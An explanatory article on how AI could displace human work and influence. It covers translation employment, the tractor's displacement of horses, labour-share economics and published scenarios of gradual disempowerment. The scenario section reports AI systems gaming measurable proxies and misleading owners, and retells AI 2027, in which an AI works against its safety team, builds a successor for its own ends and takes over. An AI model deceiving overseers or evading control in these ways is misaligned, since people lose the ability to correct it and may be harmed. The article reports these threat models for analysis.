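# How AI could displace other fields of human activity, and whether society would lose its balance

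## What it means for AI to displace a field of human activity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as translating a contract, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Machines have taken over human work since the Industrial Revolution, usually a trade or two at a time. AI has a wider reach because closely related systems can work in offices, ministries, laboratories and recording studios. Some researchers have begun to ask what would happen to a society in which few activities still needed people. Others expect the change to be slow, or to stop well short of that.

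As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with little further instruction. They write software, solve open problems in mathematics, and produce prose, pictures and music. Robots may eventually outdo people at physical labour, but they do not yet.

### Tasks, people and influence

Machines take over tasks, which are single pieces of work such as checking an invoice. A job is the bundle of tasks an employer hires someone to do. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) treat tasks as the building blocks of work and tie a worker's pay largely to the tasks that worker can perform. A worker can therefore keep a job after software takes over half of the week's tasks, or lose it after software takes over only one, if that was the task the employer was paying for.

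People often use the word "displacement" for three separate events in a domain, which is a broad area of human activity with its own practitioners and standards. The smallest is task automation, in which a machine does a piece of work that a person used to do. Displacement in the strict sense means that AI does so much of the work people used to do that the domain needs fewer of them. Loss of influence means that people no longer direct what the domain produces or how it develops. Marginalisation here means that people have lost influence over a domain but are still busy working in it.

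Translation shows that machines can automate a field's tasks on an enormous scale for years before the number of workers falls. Google launched its free translation service in 2006, but the number of translators employed in the United States kept rising, steeply until about 2010 and then very slowly, according to the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026). Automation still prevented some new jobs from being created. The Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets and found lower translator employment where people used Google Translate more. An article on the Convoco website about their study puts the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023. The number of translators began to fall only in the past five years or so, and their share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak.

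A field can employ fewer people without losing influence. Enrique Dans, writing for the policy institute CEPA, reported that the European Commission, the European Union's executive, cut its permanent translators from 2,450 to around 2,000 while their yearly load grew from 2 million pages in 2013 to 2.5 million in 2022. The staff numbers probably include managers and support staff, because the Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) gives a total staff of 1,895, of whom 68% are language experts. Outsourcing explains part of the cut. Over roughly the same years, the output of the Commission's own machine translation system grew from 19 million pages in 2017 to 890 million in 2025, more than 350 times the human service's output.

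At the European Commission, people still decide what the official text says. Translators may choose to use machine output, and in-house staff check the work of outside contractors. In its public notice, *Use of machine translation on Europa*, the Commission tells readers not to run EU legislation through the system. Every language version of an EU law has equal legal force, so a mistranslated clause is a legal problem. This gives the Commission a reason to keep people in charge of the wording, one that a subtitling agency does not have.

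In subtitling, many agencies now have a machine translate the script and pay a freelancer to correct it, a job called post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency paid $5 per minute of video for translation and $1.50 for post-editing. The freelancer still reads every line, but most of the wording is already there. In a survey of members of Quebec's professional association of translators (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026, *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*), more respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translating to correcting. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it and 52.8% were not. Most of these translators are still in the profession but have less say over the text.

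People at the top of an organisation can also lose influence while keeping their posts. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, imagines a company board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. It also imagines officials who don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change what those systems do. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* interviews researchers who fear that people in general could end up as mere "approvers". These scenarios are forecasts, whereas the translators' troubles are documented.

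### Automation and assistance

Whether people keep a role in a field depends partly on whether they use AI for automation or assistance. Automation means that AI does a task instead of a person. Assistance, which economists also call augmentation or collaboration, means that AI helps a person do the task better or take on a harder one.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference between replacing expertise and extending it with invented tools for aircraft mechanics, a certified trade with median pay of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. One tool uses cameras on a hard hat to show an untrained worker which screw to turn. An airline that owned it would have no reason to keep paying for a mechanic's training, so wages would fall even if the airline hired more workers. Another tool suggests tests, fills in the paperwork and leaves the diagnosis to a trained mechanic, who can then do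 more with the same knowledge. Even this tool can hurt veteran mechanics, because it lets beginners compete with them for repairs that only veterans used to do.

The same economists expect AI to be more useful as an assistant than as a replacement in most expert work. They argue that an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool such as a stethoscope or a laser level only has to improve on what its user could do without it. The argument is strong for surgery, but weaker where error rates fall or where buyers will accept mistakes to save money. Translation seems to be a market where buyers will accept them, as the Financial Times has been told that more companies are dropping the human check.

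It matters which tasks AI takes over, as well as how many. According to the newsletter, AI has taken over typing code from experienced software developers, who still design the system and coordinate between teams. Translators, by contrast, lost the part of their work that called for judgement, finding the right words in another language, and kept the proofreading.

The same AI model can augment a person's work or automate it. The AI company Anthropic (2026) compared how people produced blog posts with its Claude models. In the chat and office products, the median conversation that led to a post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a product built for longer independent work, the median session contained one human instruction. Part of that gap reflects the stronger models behind Claude Code, but users still delegated more there across all kinds of output when Anthropic compared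 sessions on the same model. In January, Anthropic had classed just over half of the conversations on its public website as augmentation, while automated use dominated the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software. These figures describe how people use a tool but don't measure whether employers then need fewer people.

### Labour share, compute, AGI and diffusion

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and patents. If a country earns 100 and pays 60 in wages and salaries, its labour share is 60%. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that it always lowers labour's share of the value produced in the sectors where this happens. Wages may rise or fall, because cheaper production can make everyone richer even as workers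 as a group receive a smaller share.

Compute, the computing power available to run AI systems, limits how much AI can do at once, much as the size of the workforce limits how much people can do. Anthropic measures a conversation's compute use in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and generates, including its internal reasoning. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. But pay and token use are only loosely related. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

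Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that broadly matches human abilities, but definitions differ in how much they require. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, people could still earn a living, possibly a good one, from the remaining work. A stricter definition, which matters for complete displacement, is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough compute.

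In a spring 2026 Anthropic survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks on its own within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, so the result is a poor guide to work as a whole.

An ability demonstrated in a laboratory changes little until people adopt it. The spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, called diffusion, can take decades.

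### The working horse

Working horses are an example of nearly complete displacement. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) charts the fall in the number of horses and mules on American farms from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to fewer than 3 million by 1960.

Tractors displaced horses and mules one task at a time. The huge petrol tractors of the 1900s could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops, so farmers kept their animals for weeding. The number of farm horses and mules of working age did not peak until 1923, years after tractors came into use. A tractor that could work among row crops went on sale in 1924. Rubber tyres followed in 1932 and made tractors better at hauling, which horses had done before. As late as 1940, 18.6% of farms had both tractors and draft animals.

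How fast tractors spread depends on the measure. The share of American farms with a tractor rose from 3.6% in 1920 to 80.8% in 1969. But large farms tended to buy first, so tractors' share of all the pulling power on farms rose faster, from about 11% in 1920 to nearly 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. Measuring AI by counting the firms that use it can mislead in a similar way.

Horses and mules almost completely stopped doing farm work in the United States. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that by 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. From 1948 to 1958, about 40% of the animals that left farms went to slaughterhouses, mostly for dog and cat food. Before the tractor, about 22% of US cropland was used to feed draft animals on farms, and by 1960 farmers had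 turned nearly all of it to other uses. The number of horses later recovered, reaching 5.3 million in 1999 (including other equines), but almost all of them were kept for recreation.

The tractor also displaced people, but they fared differently from horses, which had little to offer besides pulling power. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor saved the labour of about 1.7 million farm workers, a little over a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Farmhands could look for other work, and Csorba noted that job openings outside agriculture sped up the merging of small farms. People can also learn trades that did not exist before. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties unknown in 1940.

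People also differ from horses more deeply, because they can defend themselves in ways that don't depend on being the cheapest workers available. They own houses, shares and pensions, firms depend on their spending, and governments answer to them at elections. Horses could not vote, they owned nothing and so received no part of the gain from tractors, and they were not customers, so a farmer who sold a team lost no sales by it.

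But some of that protection may depend on people working. Most customers spend wages, and much of a state's tax revenue comes from wages. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced the term gradual disempowerment, told CBS News that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight in the army, and that a state that no longer needed them would be less likely to stay democratic. His argument draws on implicit alignment, the tendency of an institution to serve people because it cannot run without them. If Kulveit is right, people's position would become more like that of horses as AI took over more of the work.

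The disagreement about AI and displacement therefore comes down to three questions. The first is by what steps AI would remove people, or their influence, from the economy, the state, research and culture, and whether a loss in one could upset the balance in which all of them depend on people and can check one another. The second is how fast this would happen, and the history of the tractor can be used to argue for either a slow displacement or a fairly quick one. The third is how complete the displacement would be. Farmers kept using horses for row crops until somebody built a tractor that fitted between the rows, and it is an open question whether any part of human work will resist displacement for longer.

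## Futures in which AI dominates, and how they differ

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two views of AI catastrophe. In the older, decisive view, a machine far more intelligent than its makers takes control in one abrupt event. In the accumulative view, smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes it to collapse permanently. Most scenarios in which AI displaces people are also gradual, but few involve a collapse. In several, the economy grows faster than ever but no longer depends on people.

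The scenarios also differ in whether anything has to go wrong with the AI itself. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what people want and misaligned if it pursues something else.

### Companies that no longer need people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. Later, an automated investment fund owns the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company went the same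 way, output could grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

Alexander also gives a good reason to doubt this story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that did, so every chain of demand should end with a human buyer. Every chain of ownership should likewise end with a human investor. In principle, one company could make mining robots out of steel while another used the robots to mine more steel, but nobody has a reason to pay for such a closed loop, so it would have to form by accident. Alexander thinks a long supply chain might also drift, because if each of a hundred companies slightly misjudged what the next one wanted, the hundredth could be producing something no person had a use for.

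In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" in which AI comes to dominate through competition rather than by accident. Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind, while the most automated ones, in sectors such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods. The companies keep expanding production until they have used up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

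Critch tells three versions of the story. In the first, managers lose their jobs first, in the second, engineers do, and in the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. All three end the same way because competitive pressure removes whoever is slowest. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant after one member wanders off. Fixing a single company or AI system would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

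Competition explains why companies would stop employing people, but it doesn't fully explain why they would stop serving people's needs. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as thoroughly, and those shareholders would still want drinking water. Critch's ending needs another cause, such as companies whose real goals differ from what their owners want, as in the story, or companies that each gain by depleting a shared resource. People have long dealt with the second problem and have sometimes solved it with regulation.

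### Getting what is easy to measure

Owners might also fail to notice that their companies had stopped serving them. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains how this could happen. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best on goals that someone can score quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting the successes. It can't learn to help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country in the same way, because that help can't be scored quickly.

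Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A police force could use it to lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints. Investors could own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers misled them about what the money was achieving. For a while people would spot such failures and choose better measures. Eventually fixing the measures would become too complicated for them, and they would hand the job to AI systems that also learned from a simple score.

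In this future, people may never all agree that something has gone wrong. They do get richer for a time, and well-informed people argue in good faith about whether things are going well. Some states slow their adoption of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. The AI systems are misaligned because they pursue a stand-in for what people want, but they need not be plotting anything. The second half of Christiano's essay adds a sudden breakdown and systems that seek influence for its own sake.

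On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not easily undo such changes. Once they had delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done. The AI workforce would also be powerful enough to stop them.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors tried to show that people could lose control without a plot or a sudden leap in ability. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, concentrate on economies, states and cultures, and use the word "aligned" for these systems as well as for AI. An economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

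1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought in order to run.
3. If the systems need people less, both influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
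5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. Therefore, if the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably lose the power to command resources or influence events. In the end they may be unable to meet their basic needs.

The second premise includes the idea of implicit alignment, which the paper illustrates with a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas have built a system that supplies it. Most of them act for their own benefit, and none has to care about the customer. The system serves customers because they have money, which they have mainly because they do useful work. If AI did that work instead, customers would stop earning wages, and there would be no reason for the same system to make them coffee.

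The argument depends most on its third premise. Few people would dispute the first two, which describe the present, and the fourth and fifth mostly describe how the damage would grow once it had begun. Part of the third premise is close to true by definition, since an institution that no longer needs people no longer serves them out of need. It is less obvious that deliberate control would weaken as well, because a society could in principle keep its elections, property rights and taxes after everyone had stopped working.

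Retired people already live somewhat like this. Most do no paid work, yet they vote, draw pensions and spend money. But workers' taxes pay for many of those pensions, and a country where everyone had retired would have no such workers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that states living on oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less, already tend to answer less to their citizens. They add that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. This also means that no existing case can test the premise directly.

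The six claims do not establish that AI will replace people. The paper argues for that separately, mostly on the basis that competition would cause firms and states that keep people in charge to fall behind those that do not. It adds that companies can copy a trained AI system but not a trained employee. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would speed up their replacement.

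In the milder of the possible outcomes, relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on investments or government payments in a booming economy that mostly builds and runs computers for purposes other than meeting human needs. Crime might fall and public services improve while elections decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural outcome to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

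In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as entertainment became almost free. Relative disempowerment need not lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who had lost most of their influence might still own enough, or have enough legal protection, to live well.

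### Institutions that work at human speed

Several of these scenarios depend on AI outgrowing the institutions that are supposed to check it. These institutions still exist and follow their own rules, but the rules no longer have much effect.

Speed is part of the problem. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher thinking about 50 times as fast as people. The copies get through about a year's work every week, so a company board that met once a quarter would have about thirteen years of work to review each time. In the scenario, the company's own staff are in much the same position, approving research they can barely follow.

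Auditors depend on records made for people. In Critch's story, automated companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the payments. Courts need evidence of harm and someone to hold responsible. The production web formed by these companies is hard to sue because its goods are plentiful and cheap, and antitrust law focuses mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing app that pays for its own computing power and has no company behind it, so it would keep running even if a government arrested the programmer.

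Elections could continue on schedule and still lose much of their effect. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Voters could still replace the politicians, but the new ones would consult the same systems.

Institutions can respond by adopting AI themselves. In one version of Critch's story, regulators demand far more detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks, but other countries attract business with looser rules, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance. Using AI to check AI also leaves people relying on the systems that do the checking.

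Another response is to require human approval before AI's work takes effect. Even in *AI 2027*, new medicines still have to pass through the US drug regulator, at a pace the scenario describes as excruciatingly slow. Such a requirement can work for as long as a state is willing to enforce it and accept its drawbacks. Critch and Kulveit's group doubt that states would do so for long under competition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

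### Collapse and takeover

Kasirzadeh's main example of accumulative risk, the "perfect storm", is set in 2040. Homes and cities are full of connected devices, and criminals hijack refrigerators and mirrors and use networks of them to attack power grids. Fabricated videos and messages have made it hard to know what is true, even in private correspondence. People behave as if someone is always watching them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves.

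Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage. When governments step up surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Eventually some event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, then, the economy and state break down, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may work superbly without serving people.

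The weakest part of the perfect storm scenario is its last step, from damage to irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much damage would make a collapse irreversible, and allows for partial recoveries along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of a permanent catastrophe, because people live in many different places and can adapt.

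*AI 2027* is the best-known recent version of the decisive view, although its takeover also includes a long period of apparent success. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on an AI researcher called Agent-4, whose training rewarded it for appearing honest as well as for being honest. In autumn 2027 the company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them. With a Chinese rival only two months behind, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own ends, and the successor soon advises politicians and military leaders. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

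In this future, many people lose their jobs in 2028, but tax revenue soars, governments treat them generously, and most people notice nothing wrong. By 2029 people either go through the motions of working or live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 a joint successor to the American and Chinese AI systems kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories. Someone living in 2029 could not distinguish this future from relative disempowerment or from a future that ends well.

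The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since publishing the scenario. In December 2025 it released a new model that accounted for limits on power supply, data centres and chips. The model's headline dates were May 2031 for AI that could replace a company's programmers and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to Isshiki, an editor at the Japanese technology site @IT. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that could replace programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

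The forecasts changed sharply on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They roughly define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

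The forecasters' main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times, which would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. However, METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

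The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks the new dates are a move in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The group's record is a reason to be cautious about any exact year. But its dates moved closer in all three updates of 2026, and two of its simpler methods, which ignore further speed-up from automation, still give late 2027.

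These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. The takeover in *AI 2027* also requires the AI to be misaligned, the people overseeing it to fail and governments to give it wide powers. A superhuman AI researcher could exist by the forecast date without any of these things happening.

### A rich world without necessary work

The same abilities could lead to a much better future. The economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which growth comes from computing power and no longer requires human work. In a benign version of this world, people live on dividends or public payments and work only if they want to. Alexander imagines governments and charities giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, and thinks this would be a very good outcome, at least for a time.

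An economist looking only at output and wages might be unable to tell this world from relative disempowerment, because in both the economy is rich and the labour share is close to zero. In the benign world, though, people can still change course. Shareholders can redirect companies, voters can tax them, and AI systems carry out the instructions.

Alignment alone would not guarantee that result, because someone has to decide whom the AI obeys. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes to slow down and the company builds a safer system. A committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials then controls it, and some of them are tempted to take over the world.

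The AI Futures Project published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, development pauses in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top experts. The slowdown still allows extraordinary growth of about 85% by 2032–33. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives this plan or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

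### The futures compared

Whether people could reverse these outcomes depends only partly on how much they have delegated to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. By this definition, a society that had handed most decisions to AI would not be permanently disempowered if it could still replace the systems and revise the rules.

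| Scenario | Speed | Who holds power | Must any AI be misaligned? | What people keep | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's ascended economy | Gradual, with no dates | Automated companies and funds | Not at first; later, profit goals that leave out ethics do the harm | Shares and some buying power, at least for a time | Doubtful, because governments can barely regulate the companies |
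| First half of Christiano's essay | Gradual, with no clear turning point | AI systems pursuing measurable goals | Yes, but without any plot | Growing wealth and formal authority | Early on; later the systems work against reform |
| Critch's production web | Years to automate, then a slow decline | A network of automated companies | Yes, but no single system is to blame | Cheap goods, and finally nothing | No, once basic needs depend on the companies |
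| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | Slow build-up, then sudden collapse | No one securely | No; misuse and careless deployment are enough | Very little after the collapse | Before the trigger, but not after it |
| Gradual disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | AI-run economies and states, with people in charge in name | No | Comfort if relative; not even basic needs if absolute | Effectively not, once it is far advanced |
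| *AI 2027*, race ending | Months to lose control, under three years to extinction | A single AI system | Yes | A luxurious income until 2030, then nothing | Not after about December 2027 |
| Rich world without necessary work | Fast or slow | People, through ownership and elections | No; AI has to stay aligned | Income, free time and a say in decisions | Yes, while owners and voters can still change course |

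The column on misalignment matters most for what people should do. If disaster requires misaligned AI, better training and testing could prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because institutions could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. One company might tell its AI to cut staff, another might have its AI lobby for lower taxes, and a ministry might replace its clerks with AI. All three systems would be obedient, but together they would leave people with less income and influence. A critic can reply that people with obedient AI could also ask it to warn them about the drift and help them organise against it. This reply is strong if most people have capable AI of their own, but weaker if a few companies and governments control the best systems.

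Most of these futures would look alike in their early years, with rising output, cheaper goods and fewer people at work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose watching for signs of lost influence, such as the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to understand. They would also track the labour share, which they say has been around 60% in the United States for more than a century. However, a lasting fall would not show which of these futures was coming, because the labour share would also fall in the benign one.

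## How automating tasks could shrink the share of income earned by work

Suppose a country's income grows from 100 to 200 while total pay rises from 60 to 90. Workers earn 50% more, but labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%.

AI's effect on wages and the labour share depends on how easily firms can use it in place of workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an ageing economy that invests in AI. In that model, more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the United States, where the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that further automation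 would lower the share again but raise average wages, though pay in some sectors could fall.

Both papers consider adding some automation to an economy that still relies on its workers. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues that if AI could eventually do everything, people could still earn a wage, but the labour share would fall towards zero.

### The compute cost of copying a task

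Restrepo's model treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, and so can computers if they have the right software and enough compute. For any one kind of work:

work completed = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)

Alpha (α) is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If replicating an hour of contract review takes 50 units of compute, 500 units can replace ten hours. For a task that no computer can do, α is infinite.

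The model assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit. It also assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how Restrepo defines AGI. AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile, because the compute might produce more elsewhere.

The assumption about α is strong because it covers physical work and work that seems to need a human touch. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that runs the machines as part of compute. For work that seems to need a human touch, he imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a person. If enough compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks, therapy has a high but finite α.

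### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit too. Likely examples are feeding people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and defence. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples. People may value such work highly, but a shortage of it would not stop growth. Both lists are illustrative, and Restrepo accepts that the boundary depends on what people come to want.

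In the model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. If compute kept growing but only people produced food, each extra unit of compute would add less to the rest of the economy than the last, while extra food would become more and more valuable. Eventually, moving some compute into farming would add more value than using it elsewhere, however inefficient computers were at producing food.

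People may keep some supplementary work because so many of them can do it that its price is too low to justify using compute. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, concluded from this that AI would not automate most human work. Restrepo is more cautious, saying only that much of today's work may never be automated. Workers would keep these jobs because their labor was cheap, so they might not share in growth even if they stayed employed.

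### From a product to a sum

An invented economy with 100 workers and two tasks, calculating and repairing, shows why automating the last bottleneck matters so much. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of calculating and repairing, so the economy produces nothing if either task is left undone. One unit of compute can do as much as one worker, but at first computers can only calculate.

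With no compute, 50 of the 100 workers calculate and 50 repair, so output is √(50 × 50) = 50. With 400 units of compute, computers do all the calculating and people do all the repairs, so output is √(400 × 100) = 200. Output now depends on compute multiplied by labour, so more calculating makes each repairer more valuable. The wage, which is what one more worker would add to output, rises from 0.5 to 1.

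Once computers can also do repairs, the economy has a single pool of 500 units that can do either task. Divided evenly between the two tasks, they produce √(250 × 250) = 250. Output is now half the sum of compute and workers, so an extra worker adds 0.5 however much compute there is.

| Compute | Who can repair | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People only | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
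| 400 | People only | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 400 | People and computers | 250 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 10,000 | People only | 1,000 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 10,000 | People and computers | 5,050 | 0.50 | 1% |

As long as only people can do repairs, a 25-fold increase in compute raises wages fivefold and leaves the labour share of income at half. Once computers can do repairs too, the same increase leaves wages unchanged and reduces the labour share from 20% to 1%.

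Restrepo proves that the same change from a product to a sum happens with any number of tasks and many ways of combining them. The proof requires constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. If all work is bottleneck work, the general result is:

output = A × (compute + the compute equivalent of all human labour)

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that people still do adds a separate term, but the cost of doing that work with compute limits this term too.

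### Why wages stay above zero but the share does not

A worker's compute equivalent is the amount of compute needed to replicate their work on the most compute-intensive task they can do. Suppose someone can do one task that takes 10 units of compute to replicate and another that takes 1,000. They would do the second, because it frees more compute for other uses, and would earn A × 1,000. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than the value of their compute equivalent. If they earned more, an employer would save money by using compute instead.

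Many people expect comparative advantage to protect human work. The economist David Ricardo's principle is that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on the goods it gives up the least to produce. If AI is like a very productive foreign country, it seems people should always have something worth selling to it.

This argument does show that wages stay above zero. Compute used to repair a machine cannot also be used for calculation, so a person who does the repair frees valuable compute. In the invented economy, each worker frees one unit of compute, which adds 0.5 to output.

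But the principle doesn't require the AI country to leave any bottleneck work to people. With 10,000 units of compute, an economy that reserved repairs for its 100 workers would produce only 1,000, compared with 5,050 if computers did both tasks. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's example only one country has to specialise. A much larger country may produce both goods and set their relative price, which the small country has to accept. People would be the small country, and the AI country would keep growing.

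A wage above zero may also be too low to live on, since the formula does not link pay to the price of food or housing. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes both compute and labour more productive. By the paper's equations, wages then keep rising rather than staying flat, but output rises faster because the amount of compute is also growing, and the labour share still falls to zero.

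### How much compute it would take

Once AI can do all bottleneck work, the labour share can be no higher than the human share of total compute:

highest possible labour share = human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Human compute is the computing power equivalent to everyone's work combined. Nobody knows this number, but estimates of the brain's computing power give a rough illustration. Restrepo uses a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹⁷ per person, the world's 8 billion people would amount to 8 × 10²⁶ operations per second. Labour's share of income could then be at most 50% when machines reached the same total, and at most about 1% when they had a hundred times as much.

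The world is a long way from either point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) that global AI computing capacity on 31 March 2026 equalled about 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second at its peak, so the total is about 4 × 10²² operations per second, one twenty-thousandth of the figure for people.

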